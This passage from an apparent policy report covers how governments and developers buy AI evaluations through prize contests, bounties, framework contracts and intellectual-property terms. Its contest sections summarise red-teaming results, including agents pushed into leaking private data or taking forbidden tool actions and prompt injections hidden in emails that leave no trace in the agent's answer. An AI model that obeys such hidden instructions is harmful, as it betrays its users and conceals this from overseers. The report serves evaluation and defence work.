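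The final ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best technique. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running for all 143 hours. The second- and third-placed systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one very large project filled their disks. About half of the planted flaws were solvable with a single standard technique, and a system that applied such techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. The researchers are not neutral, since some competed for the winning team and others helped to organise the contest, but they had the full competition database and the code of all seven systems.

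Small details in the scoring rules had a large effect on the prize money. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the accuracy penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. The penalty was reasonable, since wrong reports waste developers' time, but a buyer has to get such details right before the contest starts.

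Holding the competition in stages gave the organisers a chance to learn from their mistakes that they would not have had in a one-off contest. In the semifinal, a team that was good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them was at a disadvantage, because it had to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for a patch. For the final, the organisers tested patches against proofs from every team. They also ran three unscored practice rounds with the finalists.

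Judging was difficult too. Zhang and colleagues tried two AI coding tools on the planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed every automated check. The experts rejected 38 percent of one tool's patches and 46 percent of the other's, all of which a contest relying on automated checks would have accepted. The review took about a week of one person's time for each tool.

Finding out what the contest had shown required a separate agreement, an OTA through which ARPA-H supported the study. By the time the study appeared in 2026, general AI models had become much better at finding and repairing flaws. A two-year challenge can produce new tools, but it is too slow for testing each new model.

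### The Pentagon's bias bounty and medical pilot

The Pentagon's CDAO has run smaller programmes that tested AI models themselves. In January 2024 it opened its first AI bias bounty, which offered the public money for realistic examples of biased answers from a chatbot. A model that treats similar people differently could give the military bad advice about personnel or patients.

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the office's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming pilot, which looked at possible uses of language models in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical chatbot. In January 2025 the CDAO reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

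The participants came from the military health system, so the pilot was closer to a staffed exercise than an open contest. That was probably a good choice, because a clinician can recognise a dangerous summary of a patient's notes that a talented hacker may miss. Someone still has to remove duplicates from the 800 potential problems, check which of the rest are real and decide which would matter in a hospital.

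### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI models. In its largest contest of 2025, held from 8 March to 6 April, entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by revealing private information or taking forbidden actions with simulated tools.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists a prize pool of $171,800 from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) supplied judges. Gray Swan (2025) announced the institute's participation four days before the contest closed. An institute with a budget of $10 million can contribute to a contest by supplying judges, without funding the prizes.

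The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, with new scenarios every week. Entrants could win money for the number of successes, for speed, or for being the first to break a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every type of scenario it faced. An automated system judged the submissions first, and experts from the institutes were available for appeals.

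The sponsors paid very little for this amount of work. The prize pool comes to about $86 per entrant, or $2.77 per success. If the average entrant spent only ten hours on the contest, the prizes averaged about $9 an hour. The contest cost more than the prize pool, which excludes the platform, the models and the judges. But the entrants bore most of the labour cost, and many presumably earned nothing.

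A follow-up contest tested attacks hidden in material an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. To count as a success, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the contest had a $40,000 prize pool and 464 entrants, again about $86 per entrant. Entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against the most resistant model to 8.5 percent against the least resistant.

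As a share of attempts, the success rate was almost the same in both contests, at about 3.4 percent in the first and 3.2 percent in the second. The first contest's headline rate of 12.7 percent is a share of user sessions, which can each contain many attempts, so comparing it with the second contest's rate would wrongly suggest progress. Even the per-attempt comparison is weak, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between the contests.

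### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers a reward for finding a single prompt that makes the model answer all five questions in a biological safety challenge. It opened for applications on 23 April 2026. The program tests whether the model's safeguards hold against someone determined to misuse it.

OpenAI accepts only testers it has vetted, and a non-disclosure agreement covers everything they find. On 9 July, the company turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme that will also cover future models, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It can choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

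The increase makes the attempt worthwhile for testers with a lower chance of success. At the old reward, a tester who expected to spend $10,000 worth of time needed at least a 40 percent chance of success to justify the attempt (ignoring smaller awards). At $50,000, a 20 percent chance is enough. As safeguards improve and success becomes less likely, a developer has to keep raising the reward to keep the same testers.

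A bounty is most informative when someone wins it, because one success proves that the safeguards can fail. If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract the best people. OpenAI can judge which is true better than outsiders can, because it knows whom it admitted and can see what they tried. The non-disclosure agreement keeps that evidence private, so a government or customer can't treat an unclaimed bounty as an evaluation.

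### Breadth, coverage and repetition

Contests are good at getting many different people to look for failures. No evaluation firm could assign 2,000 testers to a project for $171,800. CAISI, which helped with the follow-up contest, calls such competitions a "unique way" to assess how AI systems hold up under attack. They can also find problems that the organisers didn't plan for, such as the real software flaws found in DARPA's final.

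Prizes and challenge competitions are much worse at covering everything a buyer needs to know. Entrants choose what to attack, so some models and scenarios get more attention than others. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of skilled entrants disproportionately influenced their results. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's o3 was added late, after entrants had practiced for weeks, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

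To correct for this, the organisers of the follow-up contest hid the models' names and gave each entrant a different default model, effectively at random. Most models then faced 130 to 160 different people. These changes make comparisons between models fairer, but entrants can still skip dull scenarios. A buyer who needs 40 tasks attempted ten times each should pay a supplier to do that.

A contest can end before entrants run out of failures to find. In the follow-up, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the closing date. The sponsors paid for three weeks and got 8,648 successful attacks, and they would probably have got more by paying for a longer contest.

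Confidential work is even harder to do through a public contest, but it is possible. The 2025 contest included several unreleased models under false names, so a developer can get early warnings without announcing a product. But entrants used the models through a web page, and a public contest is a poor place to test a model with its safeguards removed or one trained on classified data. OpenAI instead vets testers and binds them to secrecy, which loses much of the breadth of a public contest and produces no public evidence.

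Contest organisers have made the most progress on repeating evaluations. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, reports that the contest ran in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty with larger prizes. Between these events, Gray Swan posts new challenges on its *Proving Ground* every Wednesday, which keeps testers in practice and gives them a public record to show employers.

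This schedule shows that contests can recur, helped by the fact that entrants need only a computer and not a secure facility. New scenarios keep the test from going stale, but they also make scores hard to compare between rounds, because a buyer cannot tell whether a lower score means a safer model or a harder contest. Organisers could repeat some secret scenarios in every round as a baseline and replace them once they leak.

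A regular contest also needs someone to run it between prizes. *Request for Proposal* (2026), from the UK research funding agency ARIA, seeks a partner to design, build and maintain an arena for testing the security of AI agents that interact with one another. Anyone in the world will be able to compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA would thus pay the operator to keep the arena working even if nobody won, while entrants would be paid only if they succeeded.

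## How do standing service contracts and framework agreements handle repeat work?

An agency that wants comparable results every quarter can negotiate the terms of a contract once, then order each evaluation under it when a developer has a model ready. But testers cost money while they wait for an order, and the terms determine who pays for that time.

### Task orders under the FAR

The FAR's standard tool for repeat work is the indefinite-delivery contract. The agency and the supplier agree on the service and how to price it, and the agency later places a task order for each job. Civilian agencies can use these contracts, so CAISI could buy evaluations this way even though it can't use the law that lets the Pentagon use prototype OTAs.

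Two types of contract suit work of uncertain volume. Under an indefinite-quantity contract, the agency promises to order at least a stated minimum, and the supplier must accept orders up to a stated maximum. The minimum must be more than a token amount, or the contract would not bind the agency. But it should not exceed what the agency is fairly certain to need, so a cautious agency can keep it low. Under a requirements contract, the agency promises to buy all it needs of a service from one supplier, without promising that it will need any. An evaluator with this contract would not lose the agency's work to rivals, but could receive no orders in a quarter with no new models.

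If several suppliers hold the same indefinite-quantity contract, the agency must normally give each of them a fair chance at every sizeable order. It can skip that step if the new order is a logical follow-on to an earlier one that they all had a chance to compete for. An agency could therefore keep one evaluator for a whole series of tests, much as it could with follow-on production under an OTA, but it would not have to show that the first round was a prototype.

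### Frameworks, dynamic purchasing systems and draw-down contracts

The closest British equivalent is the framework agreement. The buyer places orders (call-offs) under it, either directly or after a short competition among the suppliers already admitted. Frameworks normally last up to four years and are closed to new suppliers, although a newer "open" version admits new ones at intervals. The buyer usually doesn't guarantee any orders, and suppliers can usually decline to bid.

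A dynamic purchasing system is a list that any qualified supplier can join at any time. For each job, the buyer invites bids from suppliers on the list. UK AISI has relied heavily on one such system, a list of AI suppliers called RM6200. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, replaces these systems with similar "dynamic markets", but existing systems can continue for a transitional period.

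A draw-down contract reserves a set amount of work with one supplier, which the buyer uses as needed. UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), bought one in November 2024 for penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes tests of up to 20 applications a year, with a total contract value of £150,000. "Up to 20" limits how many tests the buyer can order but doesn't oblige it to order any. If the contract value covers one year and the buyer uses all 20 tests, each costs £7,500. The contract covers software applications rather than AI models, but an agency could reserve model evaluations in the same way.

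### Who pays when orders don't come

If the buyer promises no minimum, the supplier bears the volume risk. It may hire staff for 20 evaluations and receive orders for 12.

Suppose a framework for the invented programme of 60 evaluations, or 20 a year, prices each call-off at $440,000. Much of the supplier's $400,000 cost per evaluation goes on salaries, secure computers and test upkeep, which it has to pay for even when no orders arrive. If these standing costs are $5 million a year and each evaluation adds $150,000, then 20 evaluations cost the supplier $8 million a year, the same as before.

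The agency could instead pay an annual fee of $5.2 million plus $180,000 for each call-off. The table compares the two.

| Evaluations ordered in the year | Agency pays at $440,000 each | Supplier gains or loses | Agency pays with annual fee | Supplier gains or loses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | $8.80 million | +$0.80 million | $8.80 million | +$0.80 million |
| 16 | $7.04 million | −$0.36 million | $8.08 million | +$0.68 million |
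| 12 | $5.28 million | −$1.52 million | $7.36 million | +$0.56 million |

At a single price per call-off, the supplier needs 18 orders a year to avoid a loss. The agency could guarantee that many, which would commit it to $7.92 million a year. With the annual fee, the agency bears most of the volume risk, and if it orders only 12 evaluations, each costs about $613,000. An agency that wants testers ready at short notice before a release is partly paying for that availability.

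A supplier without guaranteed work will probably charge more or keep a smaller team. It could also sell its staff's idle time to AI developers, which may create a conflict of interest.

The two systems also differ when evaluations become more expensive. If the cost of each rises to $520,000, as in the third year of the earlier example, a supplier with a fixed-price indefinite-quantity contract would have to accept orders at $440,000 and lose $80,000 on each. Under a framework with a competition for each call-off, the supplier could bid more or not bid, which makes it safer but could leave the agency with no evaluation.

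### How UK AISI has bought evaluations

UK AISI's contract notices are unusually informative about how a government buys evaluations repeatedly. In January 2024, when the institute was a few months old, it made two direct awards, which are contracts given without competition. Pattern Labs, a young American security company, received £195,434 for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice (DSIT, 2024). Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, received £107,166.82 for red-teaming with human experts (DSIT (2024) first named the wrong supplier and later corrected the notice).

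Within about two months of the start dates, DSIT had extended both contracts and raised each contract's value by exactly 50 percent. The cyber contract rose to £293,151, according to DSIT's *Amendment to Cyber, Safeguards and Advisory work FTS notice* (2024). The red-teaming contract rose to £160,750.23, which took it over the threshold for the government's main tender website, so DSIT published a second notice there. In that notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, DSIT said that only Turing Innovations could supply the service "owing to technical reasons".

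The regulations then in force let a buyer order extra services from an existing supplier without a new competition if switching was impractical and the price rose by no more than 50 percent. DSIT's notices don't cite this rule for the increases, but both reached the limit exactly, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Pattern Labs received another contract, worth almost £460,000, which began on 17 September 2024. PublicTechnology reported that it ran for six months, with a possible extension of three. After a month of planning, the company had to deliver new attacks, protections and test data continuously, and meet an AISI researcher every week. Continuous delivery is a sensible way to keep up with fast-changing attacks, but without a fixed number of tests, the buyer has a harder time showing that the supplier has delivered too little.

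By then UK AISI was also inviting wider competition. In August 2024 it opened a £950,000 tender for chemical and biological evaluations to all suppliers, who had a month to bid. The work would last 12 months, with a possible six-month extension. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) warned that a contract would not guarantee later ones.

In October 2024 the institute hired a small company, Smarter Society, to run a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) valued the contract at £2.3 million, within a range of £0 to £5.3 million, and said the aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations". A fund like this can help small evaluators, who may be able to deal with its administrator instead of bidding for a government contract themselves. However, the contract lasted only until 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, and the institute still needed evaluations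 after that.

UK AISI orders research and analysis from the consultancy Frontier Economics as needs arise, using separate statements of work under a two-year, £3 million contract that began in January 2025. DSIT (2025) justified the arrangement by the need to commission work "at pace" from a supplier that has built up knowledge of the institute.

The closest thing to a standing evaluation contract came in July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) reports that Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a call-off contract under RM6200. The notice gives an initial value of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million. Quality counted for 70 percent of the bid score, price for 20 and social value for 10, which limits how much a bidder could gain by offering less testing at a lower price.

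A month later, the survey company Prolific won a £5 million contract to supply participants and a platform for about 40 to 60 studies of how AI affects people. Around 20 of these would measure "uplift", meaning how much AI improves people's performance at particular tasks. DSIT (2025) expected each uplift study to need about 200 people for four hours, and most of the others to need about 1,000 people for between 10 and 90 minutes. On those figures, the studies would take between about 19,000 and 76,000 hours of participants' time, so the full £5 million would work out at between £66 and £259 per hour. A supplier paid a flat price per study would face a large risk that the studies would be long. Charging by participant and by hour would reduce that risk.

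UK AISI also gives grants. Its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project in 2025 for work on gaps in the institute's research priorities (DSIT, 2025). Grants suit inventing new tests, since researchers propose their own projects, but they are a poor way to get the same test run on every new model by a set date.

### The £19.5 million framework

UK AISI planned to bring much of this buying together. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), published on 15 January, announced a possible framework with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. It would cover evaluations, red-teaming and human studies in areas such as chemistry, biology, cyber misuse, persuasion and autonomous systems. DSIT expected to publish the tender notice on 1 May 2025 but was not obliged to.

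There is no clear public sign that DSIT ever awarded the framework. The later contracts suggest it was not available that summer, because Rethink Priorities and Prolific both won contracts through RM6200 for work the framework was meant to cover. Those two contracts total up to £10 million, more than half of the framework's planned value. This doesn't prove that DSIT dropped the plan, and notices can appear very late. The evaluation fund's notice appeared a year after bidding closed.

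If the framework was never awarded, that may be because it would have added little to RM6200, which already gave the institute a lawful way to buy quickly and allowed new evaluators to join at any time. A dedicated framework could have offered terms written for frontier AI work and security requirements that every supplier had already accepted, which might have made each call-off faster to arrange.

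### Direct awards and call-offs compared

UK AISI's two direct awards started 10 and 17 days after the closing dates in their notices, while two of its call-offs started 31 and 56 days after theirs. The first call-off paid RAND Europe £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure (DSIT (2026)). The second paid the AI company Faculty £298,630 to improve the institute's descriptions of how attackers might defeat a model's safeguards (DSIT (2024)).

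The notices also give award dates, which help explain the difference. The table adds the evaluation fund, another call-off.

| Supplier | Route | Days from closing to award | Days from award to start | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turing Innovations | Direct award | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pattern Labs | Direct award | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| RAND Europe | Call-off | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Faculty | Call-off | 30 | 26 | 56 |
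| Smarter Society | Call-off | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The "closing date" of a direct award is the day of the award, so the first two totals include no time for choosing a supplier. After UK AISI made the award, RAND Europe started as quickly as Pattern Labs, even though Christmas fell in between. The original four cases show that in these two call-offs the institute took two to four weeks to make an award after receiving bids, a step that a direct award avoids.

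The recorded dates don't show how long either route takes from the decision to buy. Before those dates, the institute had to write a specification and wait for bids for the call-offs, and it presumably had to negotiate with its chosen suppliers for the direct awards. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of the route from the effects of the year, the type of work or the staff available. Neither call-off was for testing a model. The fund started after only 12 days, so a call-off can be about as fast as a direct award, though the fund's official category covers both competitions and direct purchases from a list.

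### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission has combined fixed deliverables with evaluations on demand. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models to check compliance and investigate systemic risks. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help, in a tender worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that bids were due on 25 August.

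The tender has six lots:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. Offensive cyber capabilities
3. Loss of control over AI systems
4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks
6. Software and infrastructure for testing AI agents

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice lists similar tasks for the first five. The contractors hold workshops to describe each risk and set thresholds, build new evaluation tools private to the Commission, and add suitable public tests. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, which should make later rounds easier to compare even if a different contractor runs them. The Commission can also request red-teaming and uplift studies on demand.

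A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the first lot. Its other members are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio will spend three years adapting its biological tests, writing new ones and comparing models with human experts. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI also promises assessments of frontier models.

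The consultancy Technopolis won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) puts the first meeting in January 2026 and the project's end in late 2028. The winners of the other four lots are less well documented. METR's contract to give the AI Office technical help could be part of the same programme.

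The money is modest for three years of work. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. In the invented programme, that would pay for roughly one evaluation a year, before paying for any workshops or new tools. The Commission will probably have to ration the on-demand tests or find more money for them.

### Continuity, lock-in and competition

Keeping one supplier makes results easier to compare. A model's score depends on the tools testers give it and how hard they work to get its best performance, so a new supplier can get a different score from the same model. The existing supplier also knows the buyer's systems and can start sooner.

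That knowledge makes the supplier harder to replace. In June 2026 DSIT gave a short-term contract to Avella Security, which was already supporting UK AISI's work, because the institute needed "immediate continuity of delivery", according to DSIT (2026). The contract covered security and programme support, but an evaluator halfway through a series of tests could be equally hard to replace.

British law can protect an incumbent too. Another direct award to Avella, recorded by the procurement database Stotles, relied on a rule for cases where switching suppliers would bring incompatible services and "disproportionate technical difficulties". An evaluator that owns the only working copy of a test suite would have a good argument under that rule. The buyer can weaken that argument by securing rights to the tests at the start, as the Commission seems to have done by asking for private tools.

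A long contract also needs meaningful targets. DSIT has given the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million over four years for a Centre for AI Measurement. One of the targets in Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) is at least three research outputs a year, but three weak papers would meet it. A better target for a standing evaluation contract would be reproducible results, the criterion suggested earlier for a prototype.

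The number of bidders varied widely between contracts. Rethink Priorities beat 17 other bidders, and 13 of the 18 bids came from small and medium-sized firms. The penetration testing contract received 14 bids, probably because many companies already test to the official standard it required, but the contract for study participants received only two. For a £63,542.92 review of UK AISI's methods for assessing risk, DSIT (2025) approached only SaferAI, again citing technical reasons.

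Some specialists also work for several governments. SaferAI belongs to the consortium that won the Commission's first lot, and SecureBio had an earlier contract with CAISI. If demand grows faster than the number of such groups, governments may compete for the same staff.

Closed frameworks can make this worse by keeping new firms out. Pattern Labs still described itself as "operating in stealth mode" in late 2024, months after its first UK AISI contract. A firm that young could easily miss the only chance to join a three-year framework. Bidding also takes skill. One week before the deadline for the Commission's tender, SamuelK's *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* urged AI safety groups to apply and offered a webinar to help them find partners. SamuelK works in procurement support and so has an interest in more groups bidding, but a week is very little time to form a consortium.

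A buyer can keep most of the continuity and still have an alternative supplier by paying a second one to repeat one evaluation each year. In the invented programme, this would cost $440,000, or 5 percent of the annual bill. The agency would learn how much the score depends on who runs the test, and it would have another team that had done the work once.

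## Who owns the tests, the findings and the tools?

A second supplier can repeat the first one's evaluation only if the buyer has the right to share the test with them. If the contract doesn't settle this, the buyer's rights depend on default rules, which differ widely between standard US contracts, OTAs, prizes and British service contracts.

### What each side wants to keep, reuse or publish

An evaluation uses or creates at least seven things that someone may want to control.

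| Asset | Who wants it secret | Who wants to reuse it | Who wants it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developer | Tester, for later rounds | Nobody |
| Held-out test | Buyer and tester | Buyer, with any supplier | Researchers, once the buyer retires it |
| Scoring software | Supplier, if it sells the tool to others | Buyer and rival suppliers | Researchers who want to check scores |
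| Transcripts and logs | Developer (the answers) and tester (the questions) | Buyer, to score them again | Researchers |
| Discovered weaknesses | Developer, at least until it has a fix | Other developers with similar models | Tester, for the credit |
| Fixes | Developer | Other developers | Buyer, if they would protect the public |
| Final report | Developer, if the results are bad | Other agencies | Buyer and tester, and the developer if the results are good |

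Logs are the hardest to divide because each one contains secrets of both the developer and the tester. A developer with complete logs can reconstruct the test, and a tester that publishes them may show others how to break the model. Disputes over discovered weaknesses are mostly about when to disclose them. The developer wants a weakness kept secret until it has a fix, but the same attack may already work on its competitors' models.

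A test's owner can use copyright to protect the wording of the questions but not the ideas behind them, so anyone who has read the test can still write practice questions on the same subjects in their own words. Confidentiality terms do more to keep a test secret, but they have to bind everyone who has seen it.

In late 2024 UK AISI offered outsiders a bounty for writing evaluations of autonomous AI agents, at about £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. This is a cheap way to get many tests, but if 40 outsiders each wrote one task, all 40 would know part of the answers, no matter who owned the tests.

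The bounty also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds, the tools and prompts that help a model carry out long tasks. These lose little value if outsiders see them. UK AISI has open-sourced its framework for running evaluations, and in November 2024 it announced that it was doing the same with dozens of evaluations. Other testers can now use and check that work, but developers can also practise on the released evaluations.

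### Inventions under standard US contracts

The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 (35 U.S.C. 200–212) covers inventions that suppliers make with federal money. A supplier can keep the patent if it reports the invention and claims ownership on time. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. In limited circumstances, it can also force the owner to license the invention to someone else.

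Congress wrote the act for small firms and nonprofits, and presidents later extended the policy to large companies. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, in force since 1 February 2026, has separate patent clauses for the two groups, but both clauses leave ownership with the supplier. The act's requirements also apply to subcontractors, as noted in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2010).

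Bayh–Dole probably matters little for most evaluations, because a list of test questions is not an invention. A new technique for detecting when a model recognises a test might be one. But patenting it requires publishing how it works, which would help developers train models to evade it, so an evaluator may prefer to keep it secret.

### Defence data rights

The Pentagon's data-rights rules matter more. They treat recorded technical information and computer software separately, so the questions in a test would probably count as technical data and the program that scores the answers as software. In both cases the supplier keeps ownership and gives the government a licence. The scope of the licence usually depends on who paid for the work:

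- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. It can use, change or publish the material for any purpose and let anyone else do the same.
- If both sides paid, the government gets government-purpose rights. It can use the material freely inside government and share it with outsiders for government work, including a competition for the next contract, but not for commercial use. The period is negotiable, with five years from signing as the norm, and the rights then become unlimited.
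- If the supplier paid for everything, the government gets limited rights in technical data and restricted rights in software. It can use the material itself but, with narrow exceptions, can't give it to another firm.

A test of frontier models may stop being useful in less than five years, so five years of protection could be as good for an evaluator as permanent protection.

When a contract specifies a study or test as part of the work, the government gets unlimited rights in the resulting data, even if the supplier paid some of the cost. The agency can therefore publish scores from a privately owned test, unless a separate agreement with the developer prevents it, but it does not gain the right to publish the test's questions.

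Officials divide the work into the smallest practicable parts and judge who paid for each. An evaluator that brings its own scoring program and writes one new module with public money can keep the program under restricted rights, while the government gets unlimited rights in the module. This is fair to the evaluator, but the agency may have a module that it can't run without the evaluator's program.

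The supplier's rights also depend on whether the two sides planned to share the cost. Suppose a new test costs $1.3 million and the Pentagon pays $1 million. Under a planned cost share, the supplier's $300,000 gets it up to five years of exclusive commercial rights. If the supplier instead agreed to a fixed price of $1 million and overran it, the extra $300,000 doesn't count as private funding, and the government is the only funder under the rules. A supplier that expects to lose money on a test should negotiate a formal cost share before signing.

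Small evaluators can get much stronger protection through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The government must normally protect data produced with the programme's funding for 20 years from the award, even though taxpayers paid for all of it. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in September 2025, and its future was still unclear when Nextgov published a commentary on the 2026 defence act.

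These categories apply only to noncommercial work. They would not cover tests that an evaluator sells to the Pentagon as a commercial service, so the simpler buying route that Congress opened in December 2025 could leave the Pentagon with fewer rights in those tests. Civilian agencies such as CAISI use the FAR's general data rules, which the administration has also rewritten.

### What the parties must negotiate under an OTA

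Neither Bayh–Dole nor the defence data-rights rules apply automatically to an OTA, so the parties negotiate IP like the other terms. Nextgov noted that this freedom is one reason OTAs appeal to commercial companies. GAO had earlier found that worries about IP were one reason nontraditional firms saw the Pentagon as an unattractive customer.

An agency could use this freedom to get better terms for a held-out test than a standard contract would give it. It needs the right to run the test again, to have another supplier run it, and to stop the evaluator from showing it to developers. For a publicly funded test, the standard categories give the agency the first two rights but not the third. The agency rarely needs the right to publish the questions or unrestricted rights to use them. An evaluator may agree to the three rights the agency needs if it can keep its general tools and sell them elsewhere.

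But omitting ownership terms is riskier in an OTA, because the evaluator will normally own what its staff wrote and the agency may have only an implied right to use the copy it received. The agreement should also cover inventions, logs, subcontractors and publication, which have no default terms.

### Prizes and DARPA's open-source condition

Of the three arrangements, prizes give evaluators the most legal protection. Under 15 U.S.C. 3719, entrants keep their IP unless they agree otherwise in writing, although the agency may negotiate a licence. The same law bars the agency from making entrants waive claims over its unauthorised use or disclosure of their IP, trade secrets or confidential business information. An evaluator that enters a secret test in a contest can therefore still sue if the agency leaks it.

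An agency can still make consent a condition of the prize. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) did this for a contest to build systems that repair software. To accept a $2 million semifinal prize and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its semifinal and final systems under an approved open-source licence within two weeks of the final. The condition covered source code and AI models made for the contest. If a team missed the deadline, DARPA could release the system itself, and a team that refused to comply faced disqualification.

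The rules exempted IP that existed before the contest's kickoff and outside commercial products that a system relied on. The kickoff was on 29 March 2024, more than seven months after DARPA announced the contest, so a team that started immediately could apparently keep its work from those months closed. The condition applied only to teams that advanced beyond the semifinal, so it did not apply to the $1 million prizes for small businesses.

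All seven finalists' systems are now open source, according to DARPA. Requiring open-source release made sense for tools that the agency wanted hospitals and utilities to use, but it would defeat the purpose of a held-out test because developers would see the questions.

### The British options

British buyers choose from a menu. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* offers four options for contracts that don't include computing services, and a separate set for those that do. (The agency was called the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026.) The options differ in who owns "New IPR", the British term for foreground IP:

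- A1: the buyer owns it, and the supplier may use it only to carry out the contract.
- A2: the buyer owns it, and the supplier may use it for other purposes with the buyer's approval.
- A3: the supplier owns it, and the buyer may use it for the current contract only.
- A4: the supplier owns it, and the buyer may also use it for other contracts and wider public functions.

Option A1 is the best fit for a held-out test. When the contract ends, the supplier must stop using the new IP, return or destroy documents containing it and, as far as is reasonably practicable, make electronic copies hard to access. According to the guidance, a buyer using A1 will not be looking to publish the new IP, but the option includes an optional paragraph that allows publication, which a buyer of secret tests should delete.

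Each contract can use only one option, so a buyer that chooses A1 to protect its test also takes ownership of any new scoring software. The supplier must then stop using that software, which it could have improved for other customers. Academic testers may also object, because they would need approval before reusing their own findings in a paper. A buyer could avoid this by choosing A2 and approving the use of tools and findings but not questions, or by buying the tools under a separate contract.

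A framework can also restrict the choice. For framework RM6367, the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* offers only option A3. Where alternatives exist, the agency's *Order Form Template* lets a buyer replace the default option after a risk assessment and management approval.

It is hard to tell which IP terms UK AISI has chosen. DSIT gave none in its notice for the £5 million evaluation contract with Rethink Priorities, and it sent bidders for the £950,000 chemical and biological tender to a procurement platform for the full details. RM6200, the supplier list used for the £5 million contract, has "bespoke terms for IPR", according to a slide published by UKAuthority. Taxpayers therefore cannot tell from these sources whether the institute could take the tests to another supplier.

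### The ARIA agreement and the developer's secrets

A contract with the evaluator can't give the buyer rights over material the developer owns, so the buyer needs an access agreement to get them. A rare public example is NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, a template for its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, unrelated to the British funding agency ARIA).

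Under the agreement, the developer keeps its chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST connecting software and login credentials. NIST may use these only for the research project and must delete them within 60 days after the project ends, except for one archived copy kept to prove compliance. NIST keeps the rights to any inventions its employees make. NIST does not test the chatbot for oversight or certification, and the developer may not imply that the government has endorsed its product.

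The agreement treats the chatbot's answers as non-proprietary. NIST can publish them in anonymised form, along with the users' prompts, the assessors' scores and its own analysis. It can also share this material with other developers in the programme. After the project, a developer may publish its own chatbot's answers but not the prompts. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, but NIST can still use the answers it already has, so a developer can't remove a bad result by withdrawing.

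These terms favour publication, which suits ARIA's pilot because its scenarios include harmless tasks such as planning meals. They would be dangerous for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since a published log might contain a useful answer.

These terms would also fail to protect a held-out test. The developer may record both sides of every conversation. The agreement bars it from releasing the prompts, but doesn't expressly bar it from training a later model on them. The chatbot must not learn between sessions and must return to the same starting state throughout the project, but neither requirement covers the developer's next model. An agency that adapted this template for secret tests should forbid the developer to log the questions, or at least to train on the logs, and would need some way to check that it complied.

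### When the evaluator coaches the developers it tests

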